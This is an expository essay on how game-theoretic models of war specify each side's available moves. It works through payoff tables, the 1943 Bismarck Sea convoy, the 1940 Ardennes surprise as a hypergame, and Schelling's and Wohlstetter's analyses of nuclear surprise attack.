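# Defining the Available Moves in Game-Theoretic Models of Conflict

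## What an available move is and how technology fixes it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties each make a choice and each party's result depends on what the others choose. The field grew quickly after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a book on it in 1944, and political scientists were applying it by the early 1950s. According to Zagare and Slantchev's *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, it made its earliest and most significant contributions in the study of conflict between states. A game-theoretic model of conflict treats each side as a player and gives each player a list of things it can do. The modeler has to supply that list before the mathematics can begin, because the mathematics does not produce it.

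Someone has to decide which moves go on the list, and this is part of designing the game. The political scientist James Morrow wrote that "the design of the game [is] the single most important decision in modeling", a line that Quackenbush and Zagare quote with approval in *Game Theory*, a chapter on NATO's conflict with Serbia over Kosovo. In their view, a model's power to explain depends less on the method than on the judgement of the analyst, who has to make these design decisions before using any of the method's tools. The analyst also has to choose the players. They point out that Kosovo could be a game between Serbia and the Kosovo Liberation Army (the ethnic Albanian rebels), between Serbia and NATO, among all three, or among five or more players if the United States, France and Germany count separately. The choice of players affects which moves are available. If NATO is one player,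 "bomb Serbia" is a single move on its list, but if NATO is several players, they first have to agree to bomb.

### The parts of a game

To define a game, an analyst has to specify who the players are, what each can do at each point where it has a choice (its move set), what order they move in, what each knows about earlier moves when its turn comes, and how each ranks the possible outcomes. Numbers called payoffs express the ranking, with a higher number for a better outcome.

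An available move is any action a player can take at a given point, even a foolish one. For example, almost every army can surrender on the first day, so surrender is an available move. Game theorists more often speak of strategies, which are complete plans. If a player may have to choose twice, a strategy must cover both choices. If each side chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice, moves and strategies are the same.

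It helps to separate what players can do from what they want. The economics textbook *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015) uses the term "game-frame" for the players, their strategies and the outcome of each combination of strategies. A frame becomes a game only when the analyst adds each player's ranking of the outcomes. In Bonanno's example, two contestants on a television show secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about her own money never does worse by stealing. A contestant who prefers an even split to taking everything, and would rather the other get something than nothing, does better by splitting, whatever the other does. The strategies and outcomes are the same for both kinds of contestant, but their preferences lead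 to opposite choices. Technology belongs to the frame, so an analyst can count every aircraft a state owns and still not know whether its government would rather lose a province than fight.

### Dominance, equilibrium and the worst case

Move *a* strictly dominates move *b* for a player if π(*a*, *s*) > π(*b*, *s*) for every *s* in *S*, where *s* is a combination of moves by the other players, *S* is the set of all such combinations, and π is the player's payoff. A dominant move is one that beats every alternative in this way. (Weak dominance asks only that *a* never do worse and do better at least once.)

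The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, two rival states each choose whether to disarm or arm, with payoffs taken from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Each state gets 2 if both disarm and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Arming is dominant because it gives a state 3 instead of 2 if the other disarms, and 1 instead of 0 if the other arms. Both states therefore arm and get 1 each, although they would each have got 2 if both had disarmed.

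The word "every" in the definition covers only the moves that the analyst has listed for the other side, so a claim that some move is best "whatever the other side does" is always relative to that list. Suppose one state can also wreck weapons factories, and that doing so would leave an arming rival with −1 and a disarmed one with 2. Arming is then no longer dominant for the rival, although nothing about the rival has changed.

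An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing only its own move. In the original dilemma, both states arming is an equilibrium because disarming alone would cut a state's payoff from 1 to 0. This test also depends on a list of available moves, in this case the player's own, so a combination that was an equilibrium may no longer be one after a move is added to that list.

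A more cautious way to choose is to look at the worst that could follow from each move and pick the move whose worst case is least bad. This is the maximin choice, and von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed it for games in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example, where the numbers are what the row player wins from the column player:

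| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| R2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| R3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The row player's worst cases are 1, 5 and 3, so it chooses R2. The column player, who loses whatever the row player wins, has worst cases of 7, 5 and 10 and chooses C2. The row player wins 5. Without R2, the row player's best guarantee is 3, from R3. The column player's worst cases become 3, 4 and 10, so it switches to C1, and the row player wins 3 instead of 5. Even if the analyst left out R2 by mistake, every later step of the calculation is still correct.

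### The standard approach

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model conflict between humans and AI systems under present law. They say they follow the standard approach in game theory, in which the analyst works out the players' available moves from "the technology and infrastructure—military, political, or social—available to them".

"Technology" here includes military, political and social technology. Firearms are a military example, since a commander with 400 rifles can order 200 of them fired and a commander with 100 cannot. Political technology includes the rules by which a body authorises action. In June 1998, as Quackenbush and Zagare recount from an analysis by Micah Zenko, France and Germany insisted that NATO obtain a UN Security Council resolution before bombing Serbia, which Russia and China could veto. The United States held that NATO could act without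 one. Immediate bombing was therefore an available move on the American view but not on the French and German view, though NATO had the same aircraft either way. Salib and Goldstein give law as an example of social technology, and in their account it works mainly by coordinating millions of people around shared expectations. They grant that people can break laws, but argue that lawyers, judges, police and soldiers will enforce the law by default, and that a coordinated change in it is slow and difficult and so unlikely to happen when it is needed.

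A footnote to the sentence cites three works as examples of the approach: Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Christopher Blattman and Edward Miguel's *Civil War* (2010). It is a little odd that the footnote cites Fearon on information sharing and Blattman and Miguel on leaders' private incentives, since these concern what players know and want rather than what they can do. The sentence also identifies the source of a move set but gives no procedure for deriving the set from it. An inventory of rifles, laws and telegraph lines supports many different lists of moves, coarse and fine, and the analyst still has to choose among them.

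A deeper objection comes from Rubinstein (1991), who argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that a good model describes the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, which may differ from the physical rules of the world. A list built from technology contains the moves a well-informed engineer would say a side could make. The side itself may overlook some of these moves or believe it has others that are impossible, and it may never have heard of some of its enemy's moves. Rubinstein's standard seems right for predicting what people will do, but the engineer's list is still useful for identifying where a player's perceptions are wrong.

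Hindsight can also distort models of past conflicts. Morrow complained that reconstructions use information the actors could not have had, and that a game written to match the known facts of a case will always fit them. Quackenbush and Zagare accept that a single case cannot test a theory. They reply that a modeller can stick to what the actors knew at the time, and that a critic can ask whether the assumptions, including the assumed choices, are plausible, as well as whether the result matches history. Their reply seems fair, and it means the move set is one of the few parts of a game that a historian can check against documents.

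### A village and a raider

Technology can add or remove moves. It can also change the payoffs or odds of success of the available moves without changing the moves themselves, and it can change what the players see and the order in which they act. An invented example, small enough to work by hand, shows these effects separately.

A village grows 10 units of grain, and a raider sees whether the village guards its farms before deciding whether to attack. If the village farms unguarded, the raider takes 4 units and the village keeps 6. If the village sends people out on patrol, it loses 2 units' worth of work but keeps the other 8, because the raider would lose 2 by attacking a guarded farm and so stays at home. The village works backwards from these responses and chooses to patrol. Then somebody learns to build a wall, which keeps the raider away just as well and uses up only 1 unit. The village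 builds it and keeps 9. The land, the harvest and the raider are unchanged, and the village does better because it has one more available move.

If the village has no wall and the raider instead has better weapons, attacking a guarded farm earns the raider 1 and leaves the village with 7. Neither player's list of moves has changed, but attacking is now the raider's dominant move. The village gets 7 if it patrols and 6 if it doesn't, so it patrols and is attacked anyway.

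To show the effect of sight, we return to the old weapons and hide the village's choice, so the raider has to decide without knowing whether there is a patrol. An undisturbed, unguarded farm is worth the full 10. We assume that a patrolling village keeps 8 whether or not the raider turns up. Each cell below gives the village's payoff first and the raider's second.

| | Raider attacks | Raider stays home |
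|---|---|---|
| Village farms unguarded | 6, 4 | 10, 0 |
| Village patrols | 8, −2 | 8, 0 |

No pair of definite choices in the table is stable, because one side can always do better by switching. If the village farms unguarded and the raider stays home, the raider would do better to attack (4 instead of 0). If the village farms unguarded and the raider attacks, the village would do better to patrol (8 instead of 6). If the village patrols and the raider attacks, the raider would do better to stay home (0 instead of −2). If the village patrols and the raider stays home, the village would do better to call off the patrol (10 instead of 8), which returns them to the first pair.

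The remaining possibility is for both sides to be unpredictable. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise, but the payoffs must then measure how much better one outcome is than another, whereas until now a ranking was enough. If the village farms unguarded with probability *p*, the raider gets 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average from attacking. When *p* is one third, this equals the 0 it gets from staying at home. If the raider attacks with probability *q*, the village gets 6*q* + 10(1 − *q*) on average from farming unguarded. When *q* is one half, this equals the 8 it gets from patrolling. So in equilibrium the village patrols with probability two thirds and the raider attacks with probability one half. The moves and payoffs are the same as in the open game, and on average the village still gets 8 and the raider still gets 0, but the raider now attacks in half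 of all seasons instead of never.

Real inventions usually have more than one of these effects. A wall, for example, is a new move, is cheaper than a patrol, and is visible to raiders from the hill. If the village can build a visible wall in the hidden game, it chooses a certain payoff of 9 over an average payoff of 8, and the attacks stop.

Whether something counts as a new move or a changed payoff also depends partly on how the moves are described. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, imagined an army that does not know how many firearms the enemy has. If the enemy's moves are "fire a quarter of the guns", "fire half" and so on, the enemy has the same moves however many guns it owns, and the army is uncertain about how much destruction each move would cause. If the moves are "fire 100 guns" and "fire 200 guns", the army is uncertain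 about which moves exist. So if an analyst reports that a weapon added no new moves, that may be only because the analyst described the moves as percentages of the arsenal.

### Impossible moves and very costly ones

Harsanyi argued that, for game theory, saying a move is unavailable to a player is equivalent to saying the player will never use it because it would bring an extremely low payoff whatever the others did. This let him give each player a single list of every move that anybody thinks possible, and treat all doubts about what an opponent can do as doubts about the opponent's payoffs. Modellers often apply the equivalence in reverse and leave a ruinous move off the list.

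A small deterrence game from Quackenbush and Zagare shows why this usually does no harm. State A either accepts the status quo or demands a change. If A makes the demand, State B either concedes or resists, and resistance means war. If war is the worst outcome for both, B will concede, and A makes its demand because it foresees this. Removing B's option to resist would not change the result, since B would not use it and A knows that.

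Players have common belief in rationality when they all believe one another rational, all believe that the others believe this, and so on. Hu and Stuart (2002), in *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, showed that without this common belief, including missing moves in the model with bad payoffs can change what follows from it. They also found a way of modelling beliefs that prevents this.

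An analyst who deletes a ruinous move from a model also deletes the threat to make it, so the model cannot represent bluffs that depend on that threat. Schelling suggested that a player in B's position might feign irrationality to persuade A that it would go to war after all. This can work only if B is able to fight. B might also bluff about a weapon it does not have, and a good spy can expose that lie by counting B's weapons, but counting cannot settle whether a government would do something terrible that it plainly has the means to do.

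Modeling an impossible move as an available one with a large penalty also causes trouble when players can make mistakes. A tired sentry or a misread order may bring about a terrible move, but not an impossible one. If players never err, it makes no difference whether the penalty is 1,000 or 1,000,000, since nobody chooses the move either way. But if the move happens by mistake once in a hundred times, the first penalty lowers the average payoff by about 10 units and the second by about 10,000. The result then depends mostly on a number that nobody measured and that the analyst chose only to rule the move out.

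Some moves that are out of reach today will be practical in ten years. Before anyone in the village could build well, a wall might have required more than the whole harvest, and an analyst who left it off the list would still have reached the right answer, which was to patrol and keep 8 units. But if the analyst had kept the wall on the list with the amount it required, the same arithmetic would also have shown when to reconsider it, which is when a wall requires less than the 2 units the village spends on its patrol.

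## Listing the enemy's moves: the Bismarck Sea in 1943 and France in 1940

Military staffs drew up lists of moves long before game theorists needed them. In the US armed forces of the 1940s, the standard form was the "Estimate of the Situation", which a commander and his staff worked through before a major decision. *Military Decision and the Mathematical Theory of Games* (Haywood, 1950), an article by an American colonel, sets out its five parts. The commander states his mission, then surveys the situation, including the courses of action open to him and what the enemy could do to obstruct him. He considers how each of his own courses would fare against each of the enemy's, compares the results, and decides.

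### Capabilities and intentions

The enemy's half of the list consists of capabilities. The CIA's *Notes in National Intelligence* explains that an enemy capability, in the military sense, is something the enemy is physically able to do that would affect the commander's mission. The list would therefore include a raid on the commander's supply dump but not a parade in the enemy's capital, which the enemy could hold without affecting the mission.

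The alternative is to list what the enemy intends, which the US Navy had tried. Hone (2018), in *What Today’s Army Can Learn from the Interwar Navy About Mission Command*, describes how focusing on the enemy's "probable intentions" drew officers' attention towards the most likely enemy move and away from the most dangerous one. It also made them more likely to judge the enemy's intentions by their own navy's capabilities, an error called mirror imaging. An enemy can also change its intentions overnight without moving a ship, so even a genuine captured plan may be out of date.

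The doctrine did allow estimates of likelihood. The CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, which disputes parts of the earlier CIA paper, defines the intelligence officer's finished product as the list of capabilities plus, where the information is good enough, the relative probability of each. If the staff writes the list before judging likelihood, an unlikely move stays on it with a low probability.

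The commander's own courses had to pass three tests, which Haywood quotes from a 1948 naval planning manual. A course had to be suitable (it would accomplish the mission in time), feasible (the available forces could carry it out against the enemy's capabilities) and acceptable (the results would be worth the cost). Only feasibility concerns whether a move is available, and even that test requires some judgement about how the enemy will respond. Suitability and acceptability concern payoffs, so a commander who applies all three tests lists only the tolerable moves, which are fewer than the available ones. Under the manual, if no course passed, he was to report to his superior, who might be willing to lose the entire force and could then put a discarded move back on the list.

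### The estimate as a game

Haywood noticed that a staff following this procedure was working through a game theorist's payoff table without drawing it. The commander's courses are the rows, the enemy's capabilities are the columns, and each cell is the imagined clash between one course and one capability. In his example, Commanders A and B have three courses each. The words are A's evaluations of the outcomes, and the numbers come from a parallel example in the same article.

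| | B's course 1 | B's course 2 | B's course 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's course 1 | Failure (0) | Excellent (1) | Excellent (1) |
| A's course 2 | Good (0.75) | Fair (0.5) | Fair (0.5) |
| A's course 3 | Excellent (1) | Defeat (−0.5) | Superior (2) |

The doctrine told A to choose the course with the greatest promise of success in view of everything B was able to do. Haywood read this as an instruction to compare the worst outcome of each course, here failure, fair and defeat, and so to take course 2, the maximin choice. A should also choose this course if B will learn A's decision before making his own, a version of the game that von Neumann called the minorant game. A commander who follows the doctrine is in effect planning as though he were playing that version.

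Haywood thought this too cautious. If A can keep his decision secret and chooses at random, taking course 1 one time in five and course 2 the other four times, he averages 0.6 whatever B does. Always taking course 2 guarantees him only 0.5. Haywood also argued that playing safe suited a country that could win by sheer strength, and in 1950 he doubted that the United States could count on remaining that strong. He added that bolder American commanders had always relied partly on their judgment of what the enemy intended to do.

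The same table shows how much A's choice depends on which enemy courses are listed. If A's staff leaves out B's course 1, A's worst cases become 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the cautious choice switches from course 2 to course 1, which now appears to guarantee an excellent result. If B then takes the omitted course, A fails. The doctrine protects a commander against the enemy courses on his list, but following it can lead him to choose a course that fails against one he left out.

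Haywood developed the comparison in a RAND memorandum, *Military Doctrine of Decision and the von Neumann Theory of Games*, and then in the article that made it famous, *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954). The article analysed two battle decisions of the Second World War and used game theory to work out what a commander risks when he relies on an estimate of the enemy's intentions. In the table above, suppose A has good reason to rule out B's course 1. A's course 1 is then certain to be worth 1. A's course 3 is worth more on average only if A puts the chance of B's course 3 above 60 per cent, since 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.

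The US Army kept the procedure for decades without adopting the mathematics. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, found that the Army had added a first step for receiving the mission and a last step for issuing orders, but still had no official method for choosing between courses of action. He thought the hard part was reducing a messy situation to a table, and he proposed ten steps for putting numbers in the cells.

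### Two routes to Lae

One of Haywood's two battles became a textbook game. In early 1943 the Japanese had to move troops by sea from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. The convoy could sail along the north or south coast of New Britain. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, could concentrate his search in the north or the south.

Each list has only two moves because the Japanese had limited ships and Kenney had limited aircraft. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016), a teaching example written for schools, says the Japanese could not split the convoy between the two routes because they had too few armed escorts. Kenney had enough aircraft to scout both routes but could guard only one. If he guessed wrong, he would need a day to reposition his aircraft.

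The payoff is the number of days on which Kenney can bomb the convoy. He wants it high and the Japanese want it low, so each cell needs only one number. Either route takes three days. A storm would hide the northern route on the first day, while the southern route would stay clear. Kenney therefore gets three days of bombing, minus one if the convoy goes north and minus another if his aircraft are in the wrong place.

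| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Kenney searches north | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Kenney searches south | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 3 |

Kenney has no dominant move, because he wants to search wherever the convoy is. The Japanese have a weakly dominant move, which is to sail north. If Kenney searches north, they face two days of bombing on either route, but if he searches south, they face one day on the northern route and three on the southern. Once Kenney sees this, he searches north too. Searching north also gives him the better worst case, two days of bombing rather than one, and the value of the game is two days.

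The two cells in the top row are equal only because the storm and the repositioning each lose Kenney exactly one day of bombing. If repositioning took a day and a half, the top right cell would be 1.5 and the bottom left 0.5. The Japanese would then prefer the southern route whenever Kenney searched north, and no pair of definite choices would be stable. In equilibrium the Japanese would toss a coin and Kenney would search north five times out of six, for an average of 1.75 days of bombing. If the weather were clear on both routes, the cells would be 3, 2, 2 and 3, and both sides would toss coins. The lists of moves are the same in all these versions, but whether a stable pair of definite choices exists depends on the weather and on how quickly the aircraft could move.

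Both sides went north. Allied aircraft found the convoy there and sank all the troop transports and half the escorts. Haywood's game gets the routes right, and its two days of bombing are close to what happened, but it does little to explain why the battle was so one-sided. The model assumes that damage is proportional to the number of days of attack, but Allied crews did most of the damage on a single day, 3 March, after practising low-level attacks, including skip-bombing, in which a bomb bounces off the water into the side of a ship.

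A Japanese staff that knew about this might have asked whether to send the convoy to Lae at all, but the game has no column for not sending it. Japanese planners had considered landing the troops at Madang, further up the coast, which would have left them a march of well over a hundred miles through swamp and mountains. After the battle, the Japanese stopped sending transport convoys to Lae and relied on barges and submarines. Haywood could reasonably leave these alternatives out because the order to sail to Lae had already excluded them. His game covers only the choice of route, so its conclusion that going north was the best Japanese move holds only if the convoy is going to Lae.

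### What Kenney already knew

Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, revisited Haywood's paper using facts that emerged long after its publication. The Allies were reading Japanese radio messages, which was still secret when Haywood wrote, and Ravid objects that this intelligence changed the game Kenney faced.

How much this matters depends on what the messages revealed. In Bainbridge's version they revealed the ports and the date but not the route, so the table needs no change. If they had also revealed the route, Kenney could have chosen after the Japanese, bombing for two days if the convoy went north and three if it went south. The Japanese would still have done best to go north, whether or not they suspected that anyone was listening. Haywood's 1950 article explains why. When each side's cautious choice has its worst outcome in the same cell of the table,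 the result is the same whichever side reveals its choice first. In the clear-weather version, by contrast, knowing the route would be worth half a day of bombing to Kenney.

So the prediction holds despite Ravid's objection, but the case is a much weaker illustration of the doctrine. Haywood presented Kenney as a commander who had weighed what the enemy was able to do. A commander who has the enemy's sailing orders knows what the enemy intends, and would search north under almost any theory of decision. Early warning also gave Kenney's crews time to rehearse over Port Moresby harbour, which improved his payoff in a way that counting days does not measure.

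Haywood's other battle better supports listing capabilities. In August 1944 American troops had broken out of Normandy through a narrow gap at Avranches. The German commander, Günther von Kluge, could attack the gap or withdraw eastwards. General Omar Bradley could use his reserve to reinforce the gap, send it east to harass a retreat, or hold it for a day to see what the Germans did. Holding the reserve did at least as well as reinforcing in either case, so adding the option to wait made reinforcing pointless. Kluge wanted to withdraw, and an American staff that knew this would have sent the reserve east. Hitler then ordered Kluge to attack, but Bradley had held his reserve, and the gap stayed open. The list of what the German army could do was correct whether Kluge or Hitler made the decision.

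Such short lists suit a choice that one commander makes in an afternoon, but it is much harder to be sure that a list is complete for a whole campaign. In *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, O'Neill (1990) found that RAND's applications of game theory in this period dealt with military tactics and hardly ever with grand strategy, although people later believed that game theory had shaped American nuclear policy.

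### The missing column in 1940

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France. The best French and British forces advanced into Belgium to meet what they believed was the main attack. Meanwhile, seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions were driving through the Ardennes, a hilly, wooded region further south. They began crossing the river Meuse on 13 May, reached the Channel a week later, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

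Bennett and Dando (1979), in *Complex Strategic Analysis*, modelled this as a hypergame, an idea Peter Bennett had introduced two years earlier. An ordinary game has one set of players, moves and preferences, which all the players recognise. A hypergame has a separate game for each player, containing the moves and preferences that player believes both sides to have. These games may differ, and one side may know this and plan around the moves the other has missed. In Bennett and Dando's model, the German game included a main armoured thrust through the Ardennes among the German moves, but the Allies' game did not.

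An example with invented numbers, simpler than their model, shows the mechanism. The numbers are payoffs to the Allies, and Germany wants them low.

| | Attack through central Belgium | Attack on the Maginot Line | Main attack through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies advance into Belgium | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Allies hold forces back in reserve | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The Maginot Line was the chain of French fortresses along the German border, and attacking it is Germany's worst move whether the Allies advance or hold back. The Allies' version of the game leaves out the third column, the attack through the Ardennes. Advancing is then never worse than holding back and is better against an attack through Belgium, so the Allies advance and expect a payoff of 3. Germany sees all three columns and knows that the Allies see only two. It attacks through the Ardennes and the Allies get 0, even though both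 sides reasoned correctly from their own tables.

If the Allies knew about the Ardennes move in the third column, no pair of pure strategies would be stable. In equilibrium, the Allies would hold back three times out of four, Germany would attack through Belgium half the time and through the Ardennes the other half, and the Allies' average payoff would be 1.5. This knowledge would halve the payoff the Allies expected but raise the payoff they actually received.

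### Had the French ruled it out?

The French had considered a German attack through the Ardennes before 1940, which weakens the hypergame's elegant account of their surprise. Marshal Pétain told a Senate committee in 1934 that the region was impenetrable provided that France made special arrangements there, a condition that suggests he had imagined an attack. In 1938 General Prételat ran an exercise in which German forces came through the Ardennes and reached the Meuse in sixty hours, about as long as the leading German armour took in 1940. When reports of armoured columns arrived in 1940, the French high command began to move reserves towards Sedan, the town on the Meuse where the most important crossing took place, but the reserves arrived too late.

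Robert Doughty's *The Breaking Point* (1990), a study of the fighting at Sedan, describes a French army that expected any German force on the Meuse to stop and bring up heavy artillery before trying to cross. The French list therefore included a slow attack through the Ardennes, which would leave time to respond, but not one that crossed the Meuse on the fourth day. Whether Bennett and Dando were right to delete the column depends on how finely one describes the moves, since timing often makes two moves in a military plan different. The deletion was right for the fast attack but wrong for the slow one.

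The Allied deployment does not show whether the generals overlooked the Ardennes attack or merely thought it unlikely. Suppose an Allied planner considered all three columns, gave the Ardennes attack a probability ε and expected an attack through Belgium otherwise. Advancing would be worth 3(1 − ε) and holding back would be worth 1 + ε, so he would advance for any ε below one half. A general who had never thought of the move would therefore send his army to the same place as one who gave it a probability of 0.4. Telling them apart requires evidence from exercises, memoranda and reactions to early reports, which in the French case suggests that the generals knew about the move and badly underrated it.

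Ernest May takes a related view in his book on the campaign. According to the University of Sydney's review, *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’*, he thought the Allies' major error was to misunderstand German political and military intentions. For a while, they had good evidence of those intentions. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying parts of the invasion plan came down in Belgium, and the papers described a main attack through Belgium, as the Allies expected. The Germans then changed the plan. May also described how the intelligence officer Ulrich Liss played the French side in German war games and had it respond slowly. The hypergame captures this part of the story best, since the German staff planned around what the Allies believed about the war and had tested how long they would go on believing it.

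Earlier decisions had also limited what the Allies could do once they understood what was happening. *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940* (Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe, 1985) argues that national planning before the invasion shaped its course in many ways. In March 1940 the French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, assigned the Seventh Army, until then a central reserve, to a rapid advance towards the Netherlands, so holding forces back in reserve was a much weaker move by May than it had been in the winter.

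### Players who are unaware of a move

A basic hypergame does not describe how a player discovers a move during play. Nor does it describe each side's beliefs about which moves the other has overlooked, its beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. Economists and computer scientists have studied these questions since the 2000s under the name "unawareness".

Feinberg (2012), in *Games with Unawareness*, builds a collection of ordinary games that includes the game as each player sees it, the game as each player thinks the others see it, and so on. A player who has not thought of a move cannot believe that an opponent has thought of it. In the example above, the true game and Germany's view of it have three columns, while the Allies' view and Germany's view of the Allies' view have two. In Feinberg's extended equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply, within his own view, to what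 he thinks the others will do. Advancing into Belgium is the Allies' best reply to the attack they expect, and the Ardennes attack is Germany's best reply to that advance.

Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, model games that unfold over time. They start from the modeller's game, which contains all the moves, and add the games that the players might believe they are in. A function then assigns one of these subjective games to each point at which a player has to choose. A player can start in a game that leaves out some moves and switch to a fuller one after seeing something he had not conceived of, such as a column of tanks in a forest. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, use a similar family of game trees but do not look for an equilibrium. An equilibrium requires each player to have correct expectations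 about the others, and people who discover a new move in mid-game have had no chance to form any. They instead identify the plans a player could justify by some reasonable belief, given what he has seen so far.

Being unaware of a move is different from giving it a probability of zero. A general who gives the Ardennes attack a probability of zero is certain that it will not come, while a general who is unaware of it has no opinion about whether it will come. A general who is aware of the attack can also learn gradually. If he starts at one chance in a thousand, reports of bridging equipment near Luxembourg will raise his estimate. An unaware general will see nothing significant in the same reports until he thinks of the attack, and then he has to redraw his whole table.

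The aware and unaware planners value reconnaissance differently. In the invented game, an aware planner who gives the Ardennes attack one chance in ten will advance into Belgium and get an average payoff of 2.7. If he could learn the German plan beforehand, he would hold back whenever the attack was coming through the Ardennes, and his average would rise to 2.9. Reconnaissance that reveals the plan is worth 0.2 to him. The unaware planner sees no value in it, so he doesn't send the aircraft and stays unaware.

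Harsanyi treats impossible moves as ruinous ones, but this does not remove the difference. Feinberg shows that one can translate a one-shot game with unawareness into a Harsanyi game of incomplete information, but that the extended equilibrium matches no standard solution of the translated game.

A player can also suspect that he has missed something without knowing what. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual move" to the opponent's list, which stands for whatever the player has not thought of. The player gives it a rough payoff, much as a chess player can judge that a position looks dangerous without finding the threat. This payoff is the method's weak point, because the player has no inventory to base it on and must guess. People who face an AI system with unmeasured abilities would have to guess in the same way.

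### Whose list to use

Rubinstein's view that a game should follow the players' perceptions is a general reason to start from the moves the players themselves listed. In his 1991 article, he applied it to the question of how many rounds a repeated game should have. Every real relationship ends, so a literal model would have a finite number of rounds. Rubinstein thought an unlimited number was the better model if the players enter each round expecting another, because their reasoning then never takes the end into account. By the same argument, a model of how players choose should leave out any move that none of them considers. A historian who wants to explain why the Allies advanced into Belgium should therefore use the table of moves as the Allies saw it.

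A commander who wants advice needs the physical list, because the capabilities doctrine exists to show him moves that he would not have thought of or would prefer to ignore. The physical list also leaves the analyst less room to cheat. An analyst who uses perceived lists can explain almost any blunder afterwards by deleting the decisive move from the loser's list, so he ought to find evidence of the perception other than the blunder itself. For this reason, Bennett and Dando's model looks weaker in light of the 1938 exercise.

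For most purposes an analyst should probably draw up both lists and look hardest at the entries that appear on only one. But people also make assumptions about technique when they list what is physically possible. The French expected a pause at the Meuse because of a judgement about capabilities, namely how long heavy guns and ammunition take to move along narrow roads. Their estimate was reasonable for guns, but at Sedan the Germans used dive bombers for much of the work that the French had assigned to artillery, and the infantry crossed in rubber boats on the afternoon of the fourth day.

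## Nuclear surprise attack: when destroying the other side's weapons is possible

Engineering judgements, like the French one about moving heavy guns, mattered even more once two hostile states had nuclear weapons. Planners then had to ask whether either side could carry out a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys so many of the other side's weapons that the attacker has little to fear from retaliation.

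### Bombers on the ground

In the early 1950s the United States planned to fly many of its medium-range bombers from bases in Europe, North Africa and Asia, because they could not reach Soviet targets from home and return without refuelling. Albert Wohlstetter led a study of these bases at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. A base near the Soviet Union shortened the flight for American bombers but also for Soviet ones, and a bomber on the ground is easy to destroy. The team's 1954 report recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the foreign bases mainly to refuel them.

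Both plans used the same aircraft and bombs, but under the original one a surprise attack might have left the United States too few bombers to retaliate. Counting only the aircraft and bombs would not have revealed this difference. The writer Fred Kaplan later cited Wohlstetter's finding as an example of game theory's influence. O'Neill rejects this because people must have looked at wars from the enemy's side for as long as there have been wars.

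In a 1959 article, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter listed what a force must do to retaliate. It must be affordable to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. If bombers had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of the last five requirements, only about 17 in 100 would destroy their targets. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) recommended the article to any reader who took the safety of American retaliatory forces for granted.

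### The armed burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two players who reason correctly could end up attacking because each fears the other is about to. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. The paper became chapter nine of the 1960 book, and O'Neill calls its analysis the first significant game model in the study of international relations.

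Salib and Goldstein cite pages 297–308 of a 2015 reprint of the book for the standard approach. In the Harvard edition, pages 297–303 are the end of an appendix on how players coordinate without communicating, and the index starts on page 305, but the reprint's page numbers may well differ. The two chapters on surprise attack, on pages 207–254 of the Harvard edition, illustrate the approach much better than the appendix does.

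Each side in Schelling's model can attack or hold back. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other side attacks | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Hold back | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The first-strike advantage is the gain from attacking first rather than being attacked first, which here is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack, so Schelling assumes both sides hold back. But a side that expected an attack would attack too, because it would then get 0 instead of −0.5.

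Schelling then supposes that each side might attack irrationally or by mistake, and that both know how likely this is. If the probability is 0.2 for each, a joint decision to hold back is worth 0.64 to each side, while attacking a side that has decided to hold back is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If the probability is 0.8, the values are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. In general, if a successful surprise attack is worth *h* and peace is worth 1, holding back is stable as long as each side's probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake is below 1 − *h*, which is one half in this example. Below that limit, fear of the other side's fear doesn't add to the danger, and above it war is certain. Schelling was looking for suspicions that gradually reinforced each other, but this version of the model doesn't produce them.

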